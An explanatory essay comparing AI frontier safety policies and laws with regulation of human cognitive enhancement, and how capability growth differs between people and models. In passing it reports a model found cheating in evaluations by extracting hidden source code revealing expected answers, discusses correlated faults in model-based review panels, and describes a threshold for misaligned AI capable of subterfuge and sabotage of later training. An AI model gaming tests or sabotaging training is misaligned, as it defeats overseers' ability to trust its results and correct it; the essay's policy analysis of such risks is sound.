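# One Safety Standard for Growing Ability in People and AI Systems

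## The gates that exist today for AI systems and for human enhancement

A safety gate is a rule that forbids a step until certain conditions hold. Medicine has had such rules since the mid-twentieth century. A company may not sell a new drug until a regulator has judged it safe and effective for its intended use. The companies that build the most capable AI systems began writing gates for themselves in 2023, and several governments have since backed them with law. The medical and AI rules rarely overlap because they arose from different concerns, but both govern ways of creating unusual mental ability. AI developers train better models, while cognitive enhancement raises a person's mental abilities above what they would otherwise have been, through drugs, brain stimulation, or the selection and editing of embryos.

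Suppose an AI developer's testers find that a newly trained model could help a small team design a pathogen capable of starting a pandemic. The developer's published policy forbids release until safeguards against that use are in place, so the model stays inside the company. Now suppose a clinic offers a treatment that turns able biologists into exceptional ones, and one client, who was already a competent virologist, becomes able to design the same pathogen. The clinic had to satisfy a regulator that the treatment would not injure her, but it did not have to address the risk that she could now design the pathogen.

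The developer's case is close to current events. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had paused general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security work could keep up. Anthropic also delayed pre-training its next model (the long first stage, in which a model learns from large amounts of data) by at least six weeks, according to a TechCrunch story quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). The clinic is imaginary, and no current treatment does anything like what it offers.

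### If this ability, then these safeguards

The rule that holds the model back is part of a frontier safety policy, an AI developer's published rules linking levels of dangerous ability to required safeguards. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) describes how the early policies worked. The developer sets capability thresholds in advance, which are the levels of ability at which continuing without further protection might be too dangerous. It promises to add matching safeguards if a model reaches a threshold, and to stop scaling and deployment if those safeguards look inadequate.

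To find out where a model stands relative to the thresholds, the developer runs dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether it can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. These evaluations use ability as a proxy for risk because nobody can directly measure the chance that a released model will contribute to a catastrophe, but a tester can find out roughly whether it gives competent help with a laboratory protocol. Setting the thresholds early also matters, because a company that has just spent heavily on a model has a strong incentive to find it safe, and a threshold set a year earlier is harder to dispute.

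Anthropic published the first such document, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies committed to publishing frameworks with the same core elements by the Paris summit in February 2025. Seventeen Chinese developers made similar voluntary commitments. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 companies besides Anthropic that have adopted such frameworks.

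Critics found the early policies vague and hard to check from outside. Pistillo repeats their example of OpenAI's first framework, which depended partly on whether a model gave "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons, a phrase that reasonable observers could interpret differently. In a review of the first year, published in its online change log, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges small lapses. One round of evaluations ran three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. A bigger problem, recorded on 10 February 2026, was that Anthropic found it increasingly hard to rule out with confidence that its models could automate entry-level AI research. It had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross that threshold, but the assessments had become more subjective than the company liked.

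Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. The old versions had committed it to bring the absolute risk from its own models down to an acceptable level, pausing if necessary. A footnote allowed it to relax this commitment if a competitor was moving ahead without equivalent protection, though many readers took the promise as unconditional. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), at version 3.4 since July, splits the old commitment between two columns of its central table. One lists what the company plans to do regardless of what others do, and the other lists what the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic states that it cannot promise to take the industry-wide steps on its own.

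The reason is a collective action problem. The public's risk depends on all the frontier developers together. If a careful developer pauses while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on the most capable models. Williams and Freund report another reason, which is a flaw in the old design. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. Any gate has this weakness if the organization that enforces it also measures whether a model has reached it.

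Anthropic replaced the promise to stop with what is mostly a duty to explain. Every three to six months, it must publish a Risk Report that assesses the overall danger from its models and argues that the benefits justify it. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk (the risk a step adds to what would exist anyway), both the board and the trust that oversees the company must approve the report. Williams and Freund initially reacted negatively to the change but came to accept it, because they thought an honest statement of constraints was better than a promise the company would probably not have kept. They also noted that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

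The collective action argument is right but incomplete, and it has no obvious stopping point. Every developer can make it about every other developer, and then no gate is shut. A clinic could also make it by pointing to a rival clinic abroad.

The current policy lets Anthropic pause whenever it sees fit and requires it to delay in a few situations, such as when it has a clear lead with a model that could automate AI research. The steps of November 2026 were voluntary. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), writing as the company's chief executive, presents them as a demonstration and asks for legislation that would bind everyone. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and evaluators embedded in the companies. It would also limit how fast AI may improve itself and set a managed pace for the frontier as a whole.

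### The laws behind the company policies

So far governments have mostly built on the companies' documents. The European Union's AI Act goes furthest. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The provider of such a model must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and guard the model against theft. These duties began in August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines and, if necessary, orders to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A code of practice, which providers can sign to show that they comply, calls for a written safety and security framework. Pistillo recognised the core of a frontier safety policy in a draft of the code.

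California's SB 53 was the first American law on frontier AI safety. Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. According to a committee analysis for the California Assembly, late amendments limited the safety framework requirement to these large developers. They must publish the framework and follow it, issue a transparency report with each new frontier model, send the state summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, and report critical safety incidents. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), the law lets developers design their own risk management because they hold most of the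 technical expertise, but it requires them to disclose it and gives public bodies the power to check it.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 contained a full gate, because it forbade large developers to deploy a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul signed the bill in December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. The amended text, which she signed on 27 March 2026, no longer contained the prohibition. The amendment also defined large developers by California's $500 million revenue threshold instead of by computing power, and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains.

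The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and large developers must register with the state by that date. On 17 November 2026 the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that the state's public records law will not cover those reports. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes a similar frontier law enacted in Illinois.

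None of these state laws tells a developer what a model must pass before release. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, makes the point about California, and it fits the amended New York act as well. What the statutes do is give legal weight to the framework the company has written. If the company writes a softer one, the legal duty softens with it. (Anthropic now keeps a separate compliance framework for the statutes, so a change to its Responsible Scaling Policy does not automatically change what it owes California.)

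Even these gates may not last. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a lighter national standard, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A draft bill covered in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) would override these laws for three years. The federal government's own contribution is an accord that six AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026. The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight, but the accord creates no binding rules, according to Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (2026).

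### The gates on enhancement

Human enhancement has no regulatory framework of its own. A treatment that made people smarter would fall under whatever law covers its method, and some of those gates are far stricter than others.

The most familiar gate is drug approval. American law treats any product other than food as a drug if it is intended to affect the structure or function of the body, so a pill sold as raising intelligence would need approval even if it treated no disease. The maker would have to show in controlled trials that the pill was safe and worked for the use on its label. No major regulator has approved a drug for making healthy people more intelligent. Some people take modafinil or methylphenidate to work better. These are medicines for narcolepsy or attention deficit disorder, but an American doctor may lawfully prescribe an approved drug for an unapproved purpose. A drug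 therefore needs approval before it is first sold, but after that its use is mostly up to doctors.

The United States regulates devices similarly. When a device needs approval, the Food and Drug Administration weighs its probable benefit to health against its probable risk of injury or illness. A brain implant would have to pass that test, but a headset marketed for better concentration might not have to, because the agency declines to enforce the device rules against low-risk "general wellness" products.

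The European Union wrote rules specifically to close this gap. Its Medical Device Regulation of 2017 treats certain products as medical devices even when they have no medical purpose, including equipment that sends electrical currents or magnetic fields through the skull to modify brain activity. One implementing regulation of 2022 put these stimulators in class III, the class with the strictest review. Another tells manufacturers which hazards to analyse, including psychological harm and cognitive trade-offs, such as the decline of brain regions that the device does not stimulate. Because a healthy user gets no medical benefit to weigh against the risk, the device must pose no risk at all, or no more than the maximum acceptable for a high level of protection. This is probably the clearest case of a legal gate designed with cognitive enhancement in mind. Every hazard it lists is a harm that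 the equipment itself could do to someone's body or mind.

Heritable genome editing, which makes changes to an embryo that its descendants would inherit, is prohibited in many countries. The Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention of 1997, binding on the roughly 30 states that have ratified it, allows changes to the human genome only for prevention, diagnosis or therapy, and never with the aim of altering descendants. Baylis, Darnovsky, Hasson and colleagues (2020), in *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, found policies on the subject in 96 countries, 75 of which prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with possible exceptions. In the United States, Congress has since 2015 attached a rider to spending bills that stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for clinical trials of heritable editing.

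The rules for choosing among unedited embryos vary by country. British clinics may test embryos only for conditions that the fertility regulator has approved, and the regulator regards selection by polygenic score (a prediction added up from many small genetic effects) as unlawful. Some British patients have used their right to their own data to obtain their embryos' genetic readings, which they then sent abroad for scoring. Germany allows testing only when there is a high risk of stillbirth, miscarriage or serious hereditary disease. In the United States, no federal law limits which traits parents may select for, and companies already sell predictions of intelligence.

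In November 2025 UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, the first global standard on devices that read or alter brain activity. It recommends that governments protect mental privacy and freedom of thought, advises against non-therapeutic use in children and adolescents, whose brains are still developing, and warns against employers using the technology to monitor workers. The Recommendation is not binding, but it is a useful guide to governments' current concerns, which are about things done to the person wearing the device.

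### Danger to others and danger to the user

Today's gates can be summed up as protecting other people from AI and protecting users from enhancement. The first half is plainly right for the frontier AI laws. The RAISE Act's definition of catastrophic risk, which Bot Mutiny quotes, requires a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes at least $1 billion in property damage. The best evidence for the second half is in the American rules for research on human subjects, under which an ethics board must weigh the risks to participants but should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. A board would therefore exceed its role if it rejected a trial of the clinic's treatment because of what a world with many such biologists might look like. This division of labour is deliberate, and it is sensible for ordinary medical research.

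But there are exceptions on both sides. The AI Act also protects people who use AI, for instance by banning certain manipulative systems. Drug control laws restrict stimulants such as methylphenidate partly because of the risk to public health. Bans on heritable editing protect a future child and that child's children, none of whom is the clinic's customer. European device law covers "other persons" as well as patients and users.

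It is better to distinguish the gates by the kind of event they count as harm. AI gates cover what the system or its users might go on to do, while enhancement gates cover what the intervention does to anyone's body or brain. This distinction handles the exceptions fairly well. Device law covers a bystander burned by a faulty stimulator, but not one poisoned by a brilliant client. Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons concerns a model able to stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. No gate counts the specialists of this kind that the clinic in the opening case produces.

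The omission exists because adults are legally responsible for their own crimes, and the law seldom blames their teachers or doctors for having made them capable. An AI model cannot be held responsible in court, so responsibility has to fall on the company. None of these laws addresses the separate question of whether a model might have interests of its own.

Enhancement also faces stricter gates than AI. Nobody may sell a new drug until a regulator approves it, whereas developers may release a new AI model in California provided they publish their paperwork and follow it. The AI laws cover a much wider range of dangers, but their gates are weaker. A common standard could combine the AI laws' list of harms to others with medicine's rule that a product is barred until shown safe. It is much less clear whether such a standard would be tolerable for people.

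Almost all of these rules bind the maker. Frontier AI laws bind developers, and medical laws bind manufacturers, trial sponsors, doctors and fertility clinics. The state punishes the scientist who implants an edited embryo, not the resulting child. Rules that do bind the enhanced person are usually about fairness. The World Anti-Doping Code punishes athletes who take modafinil for a competition, and since 2011 Duke University has treated using prescription drugs without authorisation to improve academic work as cheating.

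One American rule does restrict people for the sake of others' safety, and it would apply to the enhanced biologist's laboratory work. Before anyone may handle the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, the FBI checks them for disqualifying facts, such as a serious criminal conviction. The check covers her record, not her skill at virology, so the result would be the same before and after the treatment. It also doesn't restrict work she could do at a desk.

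### What neutrality would mean

A neutral standard treats cases alike when they match in risk and in moral standing (having interests or rights that others must take into account for one's own sake). It allows different treatment when minds differ in how dangerous they are or in what others owe them, but not solely because they differ in what they are made of or where they came from. The definition leaves open whether any AI system and any human being match in both respects.

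A single safety standard for people and AI systems can mean at least three things: the same rule, the same burden of proof, or the same outcome. A small calculation with invented numbers will show how easily a standard can meet one of these meanings without meeting the others.

Suppose no step may add more than one in 100,000 to the yearly chance of a man-made pandemic, and that one person in ten million would try to cause one in any given year. The clinic treats a single biologist and raises her chance of succeeding, if she tried, from 1% to 20%. The added risk is 0.19 × 1/10,000,000, or about two in a hundred million, so the treatment passes easily. The AI model raises the chance of success only from 1% to 2%, but a hundred million people can use it, and at the same rate ten of them would try. The added risk is roughly 10 × 0.01, or one in ten, so the model fails because it exceeds the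 limit by a factor of ten thousand.

The same rule produced opposite outcomes, and the arithmetic did not depend on what either mind is made of. If the clinic treated ten million people, it would fail too, with an added risk of about one in five. So a difference in outcome between a person and a machine does not show that a standard is biased. A model may need to be locked up even if it knows no more than a professor, because there is only one professor and there can be many copies of the model. A standard should therefore not be required to produce the same outcome for both. Different outcomes are still a reason to check the standard, because somebody ought to be able to identify the difference in risk or standing that explains them.

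The example's numbers were made up, and nobody has real ones, so the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. Anthropic's industry-wide recommendations put it on the developer, who should make a strong argument that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. The law does nearly the reverse for people. They may learn whatever they like, and the state must prove what someone did before locking them up. A model and a person could therefore face the same written rule with the same evidence missing, and only the person would pass. That might be justified. Humanity has long experience of what people are like, and refusing someone an improvement to their own mind may wrong them in a way that withholding a model does not wrong anyone. But somebody has to give and defend these reasons, because applying the same rule to both does not supply them.

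Technology-neutral regulation is a related legal principle that a law should govern effects or conduct without favouring a particular technology. It spread through telecommunications and internet law in the 1990s and 2000s. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for instance, states that the protection of people should not depend on the techniques used to process their data. Reed (2007), in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, observed that the phrase covers several different aims. A law can regulate behaviour regardless of the technology involved, or it can be written for one technology without favouring any particular way of building it. Ohm (2010), in *The Argument Against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws*, argued against the principle on the grounds that laws tied to a particular technology go out of date, which usefully forces legislators to look again when the facts change.

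Current AI laws fail even the modest version. A threshold of 10^26 training operations measures computing and has no useful counterpart in a brain. SB 53's basic definition of an AI model is looser. A committee analysis of an earlier draft, written for the California Assembly, describes an AI model as "an engineered or machine-based system" that infers from its input how to produce outputs that can influence its surroundings. Read literally, that might include a person with an edited genome, though nobody intended it to, and the law's duties apply only to models above the computing threshold.

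Technology-neutral regulation also stops short of what a neutral standard needs. It treats different tools alike, but people are always the ones the tools serve or harm, and they have rights that no tool has. A standard for minds would both protect people and test them. The legal tradition offers good advice about drafting (write the rule around the harm, and expect to revise it) but very little about rules that put people in both roles.

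No law or published policy appears to set a single gate for both AI systems and enhanced people. The institutions that might have written one have handled the two subjects separately. UNESCO adopted a recommendation on AI in 2021 and one on neurotechnology in 2025. The Council of Europe has the Oviedo Convention for biomedicine and, since 2024, a separate convention for AI. A brain implant containing AI software could come under both the EU's device law and its AI Act, but both would regulate it as a product, and neither covers what the wearer might do with a better mind. Even Amodei, who remarks in passing that AI is much like the human mind in its capacity for great good and great ill, applies all five of his principles only to AI.

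The nearest thing to an exception is in Anthropic's policy. For models that can automate AI research, the company plans to log all critical development work and search the logs for worrying conduct by insiders, which include both human employees and AI systems. Its recommendations for the industry go further and would restrict what any employee, including the chief executive, can do with the models. These rules depend on access, so an employee whose abilities suddenly grew would face the same monitoring as before.

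## How ability grows in people and in machines

No known treatment can suddenly increase an employee's abilities. Methods tried on adults give small gains, mostly on narrow tasks, and the most promising method for raising general intelligence works only on embryos. AI developers, by contrast, release stronger models every few months. Human and AI abilities grow in different ways and at different rates, so the same ability can pose very different risks in a person and in a machine.

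### Drugs, currents and implants

Methylphenidate, sold as Ritalin, probably has the clearest measured effect of any supposed smart drug. *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement* describes a meta-analysis of randomized trials in which the drug improved memory somewhat but did not significantly improve attention or executive function (roughly, planning and self-control). According to *The impact of neuroscience on society*, the benefit appears mainly when testers ask people to recall or recognise something after a delay. That suggests the drug helps the brain store what it has learned, which is useful before an exam but is different from reasoning better.

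*Pills or Push-Ups?* reports that methylphenidate improved performance on memory tests by 1.4 standard deviations. On an IQ scale, where one standard deviation is 15 points, a gain of that size would be 21 points, but nobody has shown that methylphenidate raises general intelligence by anything close to that. The same review concludes that methylphenidate, modafinil and caffeine work no better than computer training, exercise and sleep. Modafinil keeps tired people alert, but trials in rested people have found small and inconsistent gains. *Pharmacological cognitive enhancement* adds that the benefits of such drugs often appear only on certain tasks, at certain doses and in some people. When that paper came out in 2014, nobody had followed healthy users over the long term.

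The evidence for brain stimulation is weaker. The usual method for healthy people passes a weak current between electrodes on the scalp, which makes the neurons underneath slightly more or less likely to fire. Reviewers disagree about whether a single session improves thinking. Repeated sessions have looked more promising in older people. In one American trial, 20 minutes of alternating current on each of four days improved word recall in people over 65, and the benefit lasted at least a month. Researchers don't yet know whether a 30-year-old with a good memory would gain anything.

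Brain implants can do much more, but so far only for people who had lost an ability. In 2021 researchers reported that a paralysed man with electrodes in his motor cortex could write about 90 characters a minute by imagining the movements of handwriting. People his age typically type a little faster than that on a phone.

*Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains why the step from repair to enhancement is so large. Screens already deliver information to the brain quickly, because the visual system is good at absorbing text. An implant that taught someone chemistry would also have to connect the new knowledge with the person's existing beliefs and skills, and nobody knows the format in which the brain stores those. This is an argument rather than trial data, but Yudkowsky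 and Soares favour human enhancement, so they have no obvious motive to exaggerate the difficulty.

### Choosing among embryos

Couples who use in vitro fertilisation often produce several embryos. A laboratory can read each embryo's genome and calculate a polygenic score for intelligence, and the parents can choose the embryo with the highest score. Nobody has followed a group of children chosen this way to adulthood and measured their IQs, so every published IQ gain is a calculated estimate.

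The calculation is short. The expected gain over picking an embryo at random is roughly

gain = E(n) × r × s

where E(n) is the expected highest value among n draws from a standard normal distribution, r is the correlation between the score and IQ, and s is the spread among siblings that selection has to work with.

For ten embryos, E(n) is about 1.54. The score used in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) explained 4.3% of the variation in cognitive ability among 919 young Greek men, so the correlation is the square root of 0.043, or about 0.21. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 in the population, but only half of the variance in the score lies within families, so s is 15 divided by the square root of 2, or about 10.6. Multiplying 1.54, 0.21 and 10.6 gives a gain of 3.4 IQ points.

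Karavani and colleagues also tested their model by simulation. They paired the genomes of real people at random to make 500 imaginary couples, gave each couple ten simulated embryos, and found an average gain of about 3 points. With five embryos, which is more typical of a real treatment cycle, they expected 2.5 points. (The formula gives 2.6.)

Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, estimated a much larger gain of 11.5 points for the best of ten embryos. They assumed a score that captured all the relevant inherited variation, or a correlation of about 0.71 in the formula. Even so, they expected selection alone to have "significant (but likely not drastic)" effects over the next 50 years.

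Actual scores have improved since 2019. Researchers at an embryo-screening company recently reported one that predicts differences between British siblings on a 13-question reasoning test, with a coefficient of about 0.36. Such a short test is noisy. After correcting for the noise and including a sample of American children, they estimated the score's correlation with underlying ability at about 0.45. The company keeps its scoring method secret, so outsiders cannot fully check these numbers. The score also predicts less well for people whose ancestry is not mainly European.

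| Score used to choose the best of ten embryos | Correlation with ability | Expected gain in IQ points |
|---|---|---|
| Karavani and colleagues | 0.21 | 3.4 |
| New commercial score, on the short test | 0.36 | 5.8 |
| New commercial score, corrected for test noise | 0.45 | 7.3 |
| Perfect score assumed by Shulman and Bostrom | 0.71 | 11.5 |

Other estimates fall within this range. *Embryo selection*, a long cost-benefit analysis, estimates a gain of about 3 points using the best genetic score available in 2016, and a ceiling of 9 points for scores built from common genetic variants. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, an essay by a critic of the industry, puts the ceiling at 6. The dispute is about how much of intelligence common variants can predict. Either ceiling would be a modest gain for one child.

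Any particular couple also can't count on getting the average gain. Karavani and colleagues considered a better score than their own, one that explained 15% of the variation in IQ, and assumed average parents. The selected child's expected IQ was 106, but the 95% range ran from 88 to 125, and the child had about a one in four chance of being below the population average. They also looked at 28 real families with many grown children, using height, which genes predict much better than they predict IQ. In five of the families, the child with the highest score was shorter than the average of the siblings. Parents who select for several traits at once gain less in each, and giving equal weight to four unrelated traits would halve the gain in each.

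### The gap between present methods and strong enhancement

Most hopes and fears about enhancement concern much bigger changes. *HIA and X-risk part 2*, an essay on whether human intelligence amplification would make an AI catastrophe more likely, defines strong enhancement as a gain of perhaps 30 or 50 IQ points, enough to take someone from average to genius. Embryo selection in a single generation cannot produce a gain that large. Even with Shulman and Bostrom's perfect score and a thousand embryos, the expected gain is only about 24 points, because the expected maximum grows very slowly as the number of embryos rises.

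Advocates therefore put their hopes in two techniques, neither of which has yet produced a human baby. In vitro gametogenesis would turn ordinary body cells into eggs and sperm, so that a couple could choose among hundreds of embryos instead of five. In principle, a laboratory could also repeat the process over several generations of cells in dishes, selecting each time so that the gains accumulate.

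Large-scale gene editing would write the desired variants directly into an embryo. This would take many edits, because intelligence depends on thousands of variants with tiny effects. If each successful edit added a fifth of an IQ point, a gain of 30 points would take 150 successful edits in one embryo, without a serious mistake elsewhere in the genome. Many edits would also be wasted, because a polygenic score can predict intelligence well using variants that don't affect it but tend to be inherited alongside those that do. The scientist who announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018 had targeted a single gene, and even those edits did not come out as he intended. SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* quotes Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight, an embryo-screening company, as saying that editing many genes at once "may be quite a few years away".

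A child from an embryo chosen this month would be born in 2027, turn 18 in 2045 and perhaps lead a laboratory in the late 2050s. This delay matters when designing a safety gate, because regulators would have nearly two decades' notice of any new group of enhanced adults. They would have no such notice with the imaginary clinic that improves working biologists.

### The current pace of AI

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported in November that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174 on this index, beating the previous high of 169 held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Scores had already been rising faster since late 2024, when developers began training models to reason at length before answering, and the new record was above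 even that faster trend.

Index points can't be converted into IQ points. An easier measure to picture is the length of the tasks that a model can complete. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, gives models tasks that people have also attempted, and rates each task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. In METR's first dataset, released in March 2025, the length of the tasks that models could complete doubled about every seven months from 2019. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. At that pace, task length would grow almost fivefold between an embryo's transfer and the child's birth.

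The measurement has become less certain as the tasks have grown longer. In January 2026 METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, also reports that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update added longer and more open-ended tasks, and progress on some abilities remained exponential, but models did worse where success depends on judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff did not consider any of the evaluations useful.

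AI also speeds up the people who build it. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, each using one of two Claude models assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Anthropic had released the two models about four months apart. The experiment tested only one task, with an easily measured result, so the figure may not apply to research as a whole.

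For research as a whole, the best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities are now advancing roughly twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and AI's contribution to research probably accounts for most of the increase. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

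OpenAI's progress doubled in speed in 2024, around the time reasoning models arrived, and Anthropic's doubled in late 2025. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread of short posts begun in 2024), suggests that both companies may have got the same one-off boost from the same technique, with Anthropic getting it later. If so, the doubling is little evidence that AI research is starting to accelerate itself. A second doubling at either company, without a new training technique to explain it, would be strong evidence against this explanation.

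AI systems also do better on benchmarks than on ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks that Epoch's staff needed done, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, looked at the length of tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, and compared extrapolations from benchmarks with AI companies' internal figures. The extrapolated lengths were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's.

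These are good reasons to doubt that a model can replace a research department next year, but weaker reasons to relax about particular dangers. Models improve fastest on tasks that are easy to check, such as hacking, where an attack either works or fails.

### Why equal ability can mean unequal risk

Even if a model and an enhanced biologist score the same on every test, the model may be more dangerous, or in some respects less dangerous, because of six properties that ability tests do not measure.

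**Speed of growth.** If the length of tasks that AI systems can complete doubles every four months, one of Anthropic's risk reports can be badly out of date before the next one appears, up to six months later. A gifted child's abilities grow over many years, so parents and teachers have time to notice trouble. This difference would disappear if a treatment could raise adults' abilities within weeks, or if AI training paused for long enough.

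AI agents can be copied faster than people can be trained. Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that, by Epoch's upper estimate, nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist if they run on cheap models. A university needs decades to produce one more virologist. An enhancing drug could also spread, but an able biologist would still have to take each dose.

The important difference here is whether a mind exists as a file, because anyone with the file can copy the mind. This would be true of a human mind too if it were an emulated brain, meaning a computer simulation detailed enough to think as the original person did.

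**Running speed.** A model that writes 60 words a second produces in an hour what a typist at 60 words a minute would take 60 hours to type. Someone who reads everything before it takes effect will either slow the model down or stop reading carefully. No known enhancement makes neurons signal many times faster, and that limit will probably last as long as people think with biological brains. A brain emulation could escape it by running on faster hardware. AI speed depends partly on money. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, so a fixed budget buys far more machine thinking each year. A developer can also limit a model's speed.

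**Shared faults.** When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Every copy of the model has the same tendency to cheat.

Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of human inspectors are corrupt, independently of one another. The chance that all three members of a panel are corrupt is one in a million. Now suppose there is a 1% chance that a model has a fault that makes it approve bad work. Three copies of the model would share the fault, so a panel of them also has a 1% chance of failing, and the second and third copies add no protection.

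The correlation may not be perfect. METR believes that cheating also depends on the instructions a model receives. A panel could also use models from different companies. A shared fault is easier to repair, because the developer can fix every copy it controls with a single correction. People chosen with the same polygenic score might also share a fault, though a much weaker one. Karavani and colleagues warned that selecting for intelligence could slightly raise the risk of autism and anorexia, because some of the same variants are involved.

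Whether a gain in ability can be reversed depends on the method of enhancement in people and on the method of release in AI systems. Methylphenidate wears off within a day, but nobody can undo the choice of an embryo once the child is born. A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off in minutes. If it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which anyone with suitable hardware can then run), it cannot get them back. GLM 5.3, whose weights are public, broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each in Epoch's offline tests, as Bogaart and colleagues report. If its developer regretted the release, the downloaded copies would still work.

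AI models are easier to inspect than people. For the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR access to the model's raw written reasoning and to a version without its usual guardrails. A tester can put such a model in the same situation a thousand times, changing one word each time. A biologist tested this way would remember earlier attempts and could refuse to continue. The advantage is limited because researchers can read every number in a model but don't know what most of them do.

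Inspection also depends on permission. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's summary before publication, and a developer that shut out independent testers would make its model harder to inspect than it needs to be. An implant that recorded the biologist's brain activity would make her easier to inspect.

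## What triggers the gate

If two minds with the same test scores can pose very different risks, a gate that responds only to ability will sometimes stop the wrong one. Most AI gates still start from ability, and AI companies usually decide how much is too much by comparing the model with people.

### Thresholds that use people as the yardstick

Anthropic's policy has four thresholds. One concerns chemical and biological weapons of kinds that already exist. A model crosses it if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. Another concerns new weapons that could do as much damage as COVID-19 or more. A model crosses that threshold if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and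 some recent PhDs from top universities. Without the model, the team would have to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists ("hundreds", according to a footnote).

Anthropic would consider its threshold for automated research crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. It would also consider the threshold crossed if AI progress doubled in speed and automated research was a plausible cause. Doubling the speed means making two years of progress in one. If an ordinary year brings three times as much computing and algorithms three times as efficient, the combined gain is ninefold, and a year at double speed would bring an 81-fold gain.

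The remaining threshold covers misaligned AI systems (those whose goals conflict with what their developers intended) in high-stakes settings. It depends more on a system's role and access than on its ability. It applies when people rely heavily on the system and give it extensive access to sensitive assets, and the system has a "moderate capacity" for acting on its own and for subterfuge. The danger is sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely, for instance by corrupting the training of the next model.

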